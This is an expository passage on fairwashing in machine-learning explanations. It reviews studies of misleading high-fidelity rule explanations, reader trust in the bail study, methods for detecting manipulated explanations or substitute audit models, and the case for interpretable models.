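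The reoffending list hides the model's unfairness poorly, since it disagrees with the model for about one person in four. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, obtained stronger results on four data sets, with four types of model and four measures of unfairness. Logistic regressions that were at most half as unfair as the model kept a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit-card defaults and 81% for reoffending. Logistic regressions are weighted sums rather than Boolean formulae, but the study also covered rule lists and decision trees.

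In the 2021 study, an auditor could not reliably expose a manipulated explanation by testing it on new people or by waiting until the company updated its model. The explanations did about as well on people the company had not seen when it prepared them. One explanation made for a neural network had a fidelity of 95% to that network and 93% to 95% to three other types of model trained on the same data.

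Fidelity limits how large a gap between two groups a company can hide. If the formula and the model disagree on a share ε of people, and the smaller group makes up a share w of everyone, the formula's gap can differ from the model's by at most ε/w. The difference reaches this limit when all the disagreements fall in the smaller group and are in the same direction. At 98% fidelity, the limit is 4 percentage points if the groups are of equal size, and 20 points if the smaller group is a tenth of the population. A formula with high overall fidelity can therefore be quite inaccurate for a minority, so explainers should report fidelity for each group.

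### How readers respond to misleading rules

A formula with perfect fidelity reproduces the model's gap, but it can still omit the variable that causes the gap. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how people react to such omissions. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender.

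Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts that the students wanted. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could also show it to people directly. They fitted three other sets of rules to its outputs. Each of 41 students saw one of the four sets, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

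| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each set of rules had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance cannot plausibly explain a rise from 9% to 88%. The students knew that the rules showed correlations, not causes. In their written reasons, they mostly referred to whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

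The misleading rules work because other facts about a defendant, such as home ownership or marital status, can partly stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a general version of this. Suppose the best formula of any kind disagrees with the original model on 1% of inputs, the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the original on 2%, and keeping those features out of a formula for this second model adds 0.5 percentage points of error. Then some formula without the forbidden features disagrees with the original model on at most 5.5% of inputs (1 + 2 × 2 + 0.5).

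The students judged the model by the variables they saw, but they could have learned more from the formula's outputs. If the groups are of similar size, an explanation with 98.2% fidelity can understate the gap between them by at most 3.6 points. Someone who applied the third set of rules to the defendants and compared the results by race would therefore find most of any large gap, even though the rules never mention race. Six other students could ask for explanations broken down by race, gender or other features, and only one of them trusted the model.

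### Methods of detection

An auditor who knows each person's group and the model's decision can check most directly by calculating the model's gap in approval rates between groups and comparing it with the formula's. This shows whether the formula understates the gap, but not whether the company intended it to, because formulas produced in good faith understate it too. Suppose a formula approves 95% of the people the model approves and 5% of those the model refuses, in both groups. Its gap is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 times the model's, so a gap of 20 percentage points appears as 18.

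*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) compares the formula's errors in the two groups to separate manipulation from ordinary error. An unmanipulated formula should make similar errors in both, while a manipulated one adds approvals in one group and removes them in the other. The paper's program, FRAUD-Detect, raises an alarm if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference, exceeds a threshold. In one test on the COMPAS data, halving the gap of a decision tree quadrupled the divergence.

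A company that knows about the test can try to stay below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it could present a model with a gap of 21.4 points as having no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, half the real one. A stricter threshold lets companies hide less but raises the risk of accusing honest ones. Shamsabadi and colleagues also prove that some understatement is unavoidable when the model is unfair and the explanation is imperfect.

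Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) propose measuring the risk in advance by calculating the smallest and largest gaps among all explanations above a given fidelity. A wide range means the company had a lot of choice. The range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS.

A company can attack an explainer by building a model that discriminates among real people but gives harmless answers on the unrealistic inputs that many explainers generate. An explainer that treats every combination of predicates as equally likely would then fit its formula mostly to the harmless answers. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for explanations that score the importance of features. The test measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict, on their own, the model's outputs on real records.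 It detected this kind of attack every time. For a formula, the equivalent precaution is to measure fidelity on real records as well as on generated inputs.

A company can also answer the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses for customers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect this if the substitute passes the fairness test. The auditor can address this by comparing the answers with decisions from a source the company does not control, such as its public website. If the auditor can match the two sources perfectly, one contradiction is enough to detect the substitution.

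The match is usually imperfect. In one experiment, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, even an honest company would produce about seven apparent contradictions in 127 comparisons, so the auditor had to look for clearly more than that. With that many comparisons, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected the substitution 70% of the time.

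Companies may also alter the data they hand over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies statistical tests for audit samples altered to look fair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews this research and notes that nobody can rule out fairwashing completely, despite several detection methods.

### Agreement in output and agreement in process

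A formula can unintentionally mislead by predicting the model's decisions from a variable the model never uses. Suppose an application has two signatures (q) exactly when a guarantor has signed (c). The loan model reads c from a database and never uses the signatures. The formula (a AND b) OR q then has 100% fidelity on real applicants. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a similar example to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead.

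More data from real applicants will never expose the error, because q and c always match, but changing one predicate at a time will. The explainer takes an applicant with high debt and a guarantor and removes only the second signature (q). The formula predicts a refusal, but the model still approves. The explainer then restores the signature and removes the guarantor (c) from the database, and the model refuses. The model therefore uses c and, for this applicant, does not use q.

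The test relies on an application that could not normally exist, with a guarantor but only one signature. Rawal and colleagues, like the critics of unrealistic inputs mentioned earlier, argue that explanations should not depend on such cases. Excluding them is reasonable for an applicant, who needs a guarantor's signature either way, but less helpful to an employee who plans to remove the second signature from the form. The formula implies that guarantors would then no longer affect decisions, when in fact the model's decisions would stay the same. Knowing which of two linked variables the model uses matters most when they are about to stop occurring together.

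Their test cannot settle the question in this example because it measures how well a feature predicts the model's outputs on real records, and q predicts those outputs exactly as well as c does.

Changing one predicate also shows only whether the decision depends directly on that predicate. If a model uses postcode but not race, changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the decision. But if postcodes closely follow race, the model may still refuse one group far more often. An auditor therefore has to compare the groups' approval rates as well.

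Even a formula with the right variables may not describe the steps the model takes. The formulas (a AND b) OR c and (a OR c) AND (b OR c) give the same output on every input, so querying the model can't reveal which one its computation resembles, if either. Finding out requires evidence from inside the model, such as the effect of removing neurons.

In the J-Miner experiments, a small network predicted which variables belonged in a rule, and its predictions were less accurate when the rule matched the classifier's output better. The effect was largest on sarcastic headlines. When Gao and colleagues also trained the network to match the classifier's verdict, the rule's fidelity on these headlines rose from 84.8% to 89.3%, but the network's F1 score for predicting the variables (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.47 to 0.36.

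A rule can reach the right verdict from the wrong variables, as it did for the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The sentence scored −2.3 with the classifier's own internal variables. The network trained only to predict those variables missed "amazing" and wrongly switched on seven negative ones. The resulting score of −8.8 gave the same verdict, but most of the listed reasons were wrong.

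### Using a readable model from the start

These problems have led some researchers to reject explanations of complex models altogether. In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If the deployed model is itself a short formula, a trigger with 20 conditions is visible in it, and the variables in the formula are the ones the model uses. The bail study offers some support for this, since nine out of ten students rejected the model when they saw its own rules.

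High fidelity strengthens the argument for using the explanation in place of the model. The third bail explanation agreed with the model on 98.2% of cases, so a court that used those rules directly would lose at most 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. In the 2021 fairwashing study by Aïvodji and colleagues, the bank-marketing explanation was at most half as unfair as the model and agreed with it more than 96% of the time. The bank could have used the explanation instead and lost less than four percentage points of accuracy.

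Readable models do not solve every problem. The lists that Mata and colleagues enumerated are all readable, but lists with only slightly different accuracy could be very different, and choosing one over another would change the prediction for many people. A company can also publish a readable model and use a different one to make decisions.

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the task. On COMPAS, the best list of three rules was about 65% accurate, while the four complex models in the 2021 fairwashing study reached 67% to 68% on a slightly different version of the data. On the Covertype data, the short formulas of Jaakkola and colleagues were 23 percentage points less accurate than the best complex method. For images and free text, even the predicates usually come from another complex model. The case for readable models is therefore strongest for tables with a few meaningful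 features. It also applies mainly to people who build or buy a model, since an applicant or an outside auditor has to deal with whatever model the lender already uses.

A formula is still useful as a testable claim. If a lender states that its model approves applicants exactly when (a AND b) OR c is true, one applicant whose result differs from the formula's refutes it. "Income was the most important factor" is much harder to refute, because no single decision contradicts it.

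A lender's claim of only 98% fidelity is harder to refute because it allows for exceptions, so refuting it takes a random sample. If the claim is true, the chance of seven or more disagreements in 100 random cases is below 1%. A lender can make its explanation easier to check by stating separately which parts have no exceptions, such as "every applicant with a guarantor is approved". An applicant who has a guarantor and is still refused can then use their own case to show that the explanation is false, without access to the model.
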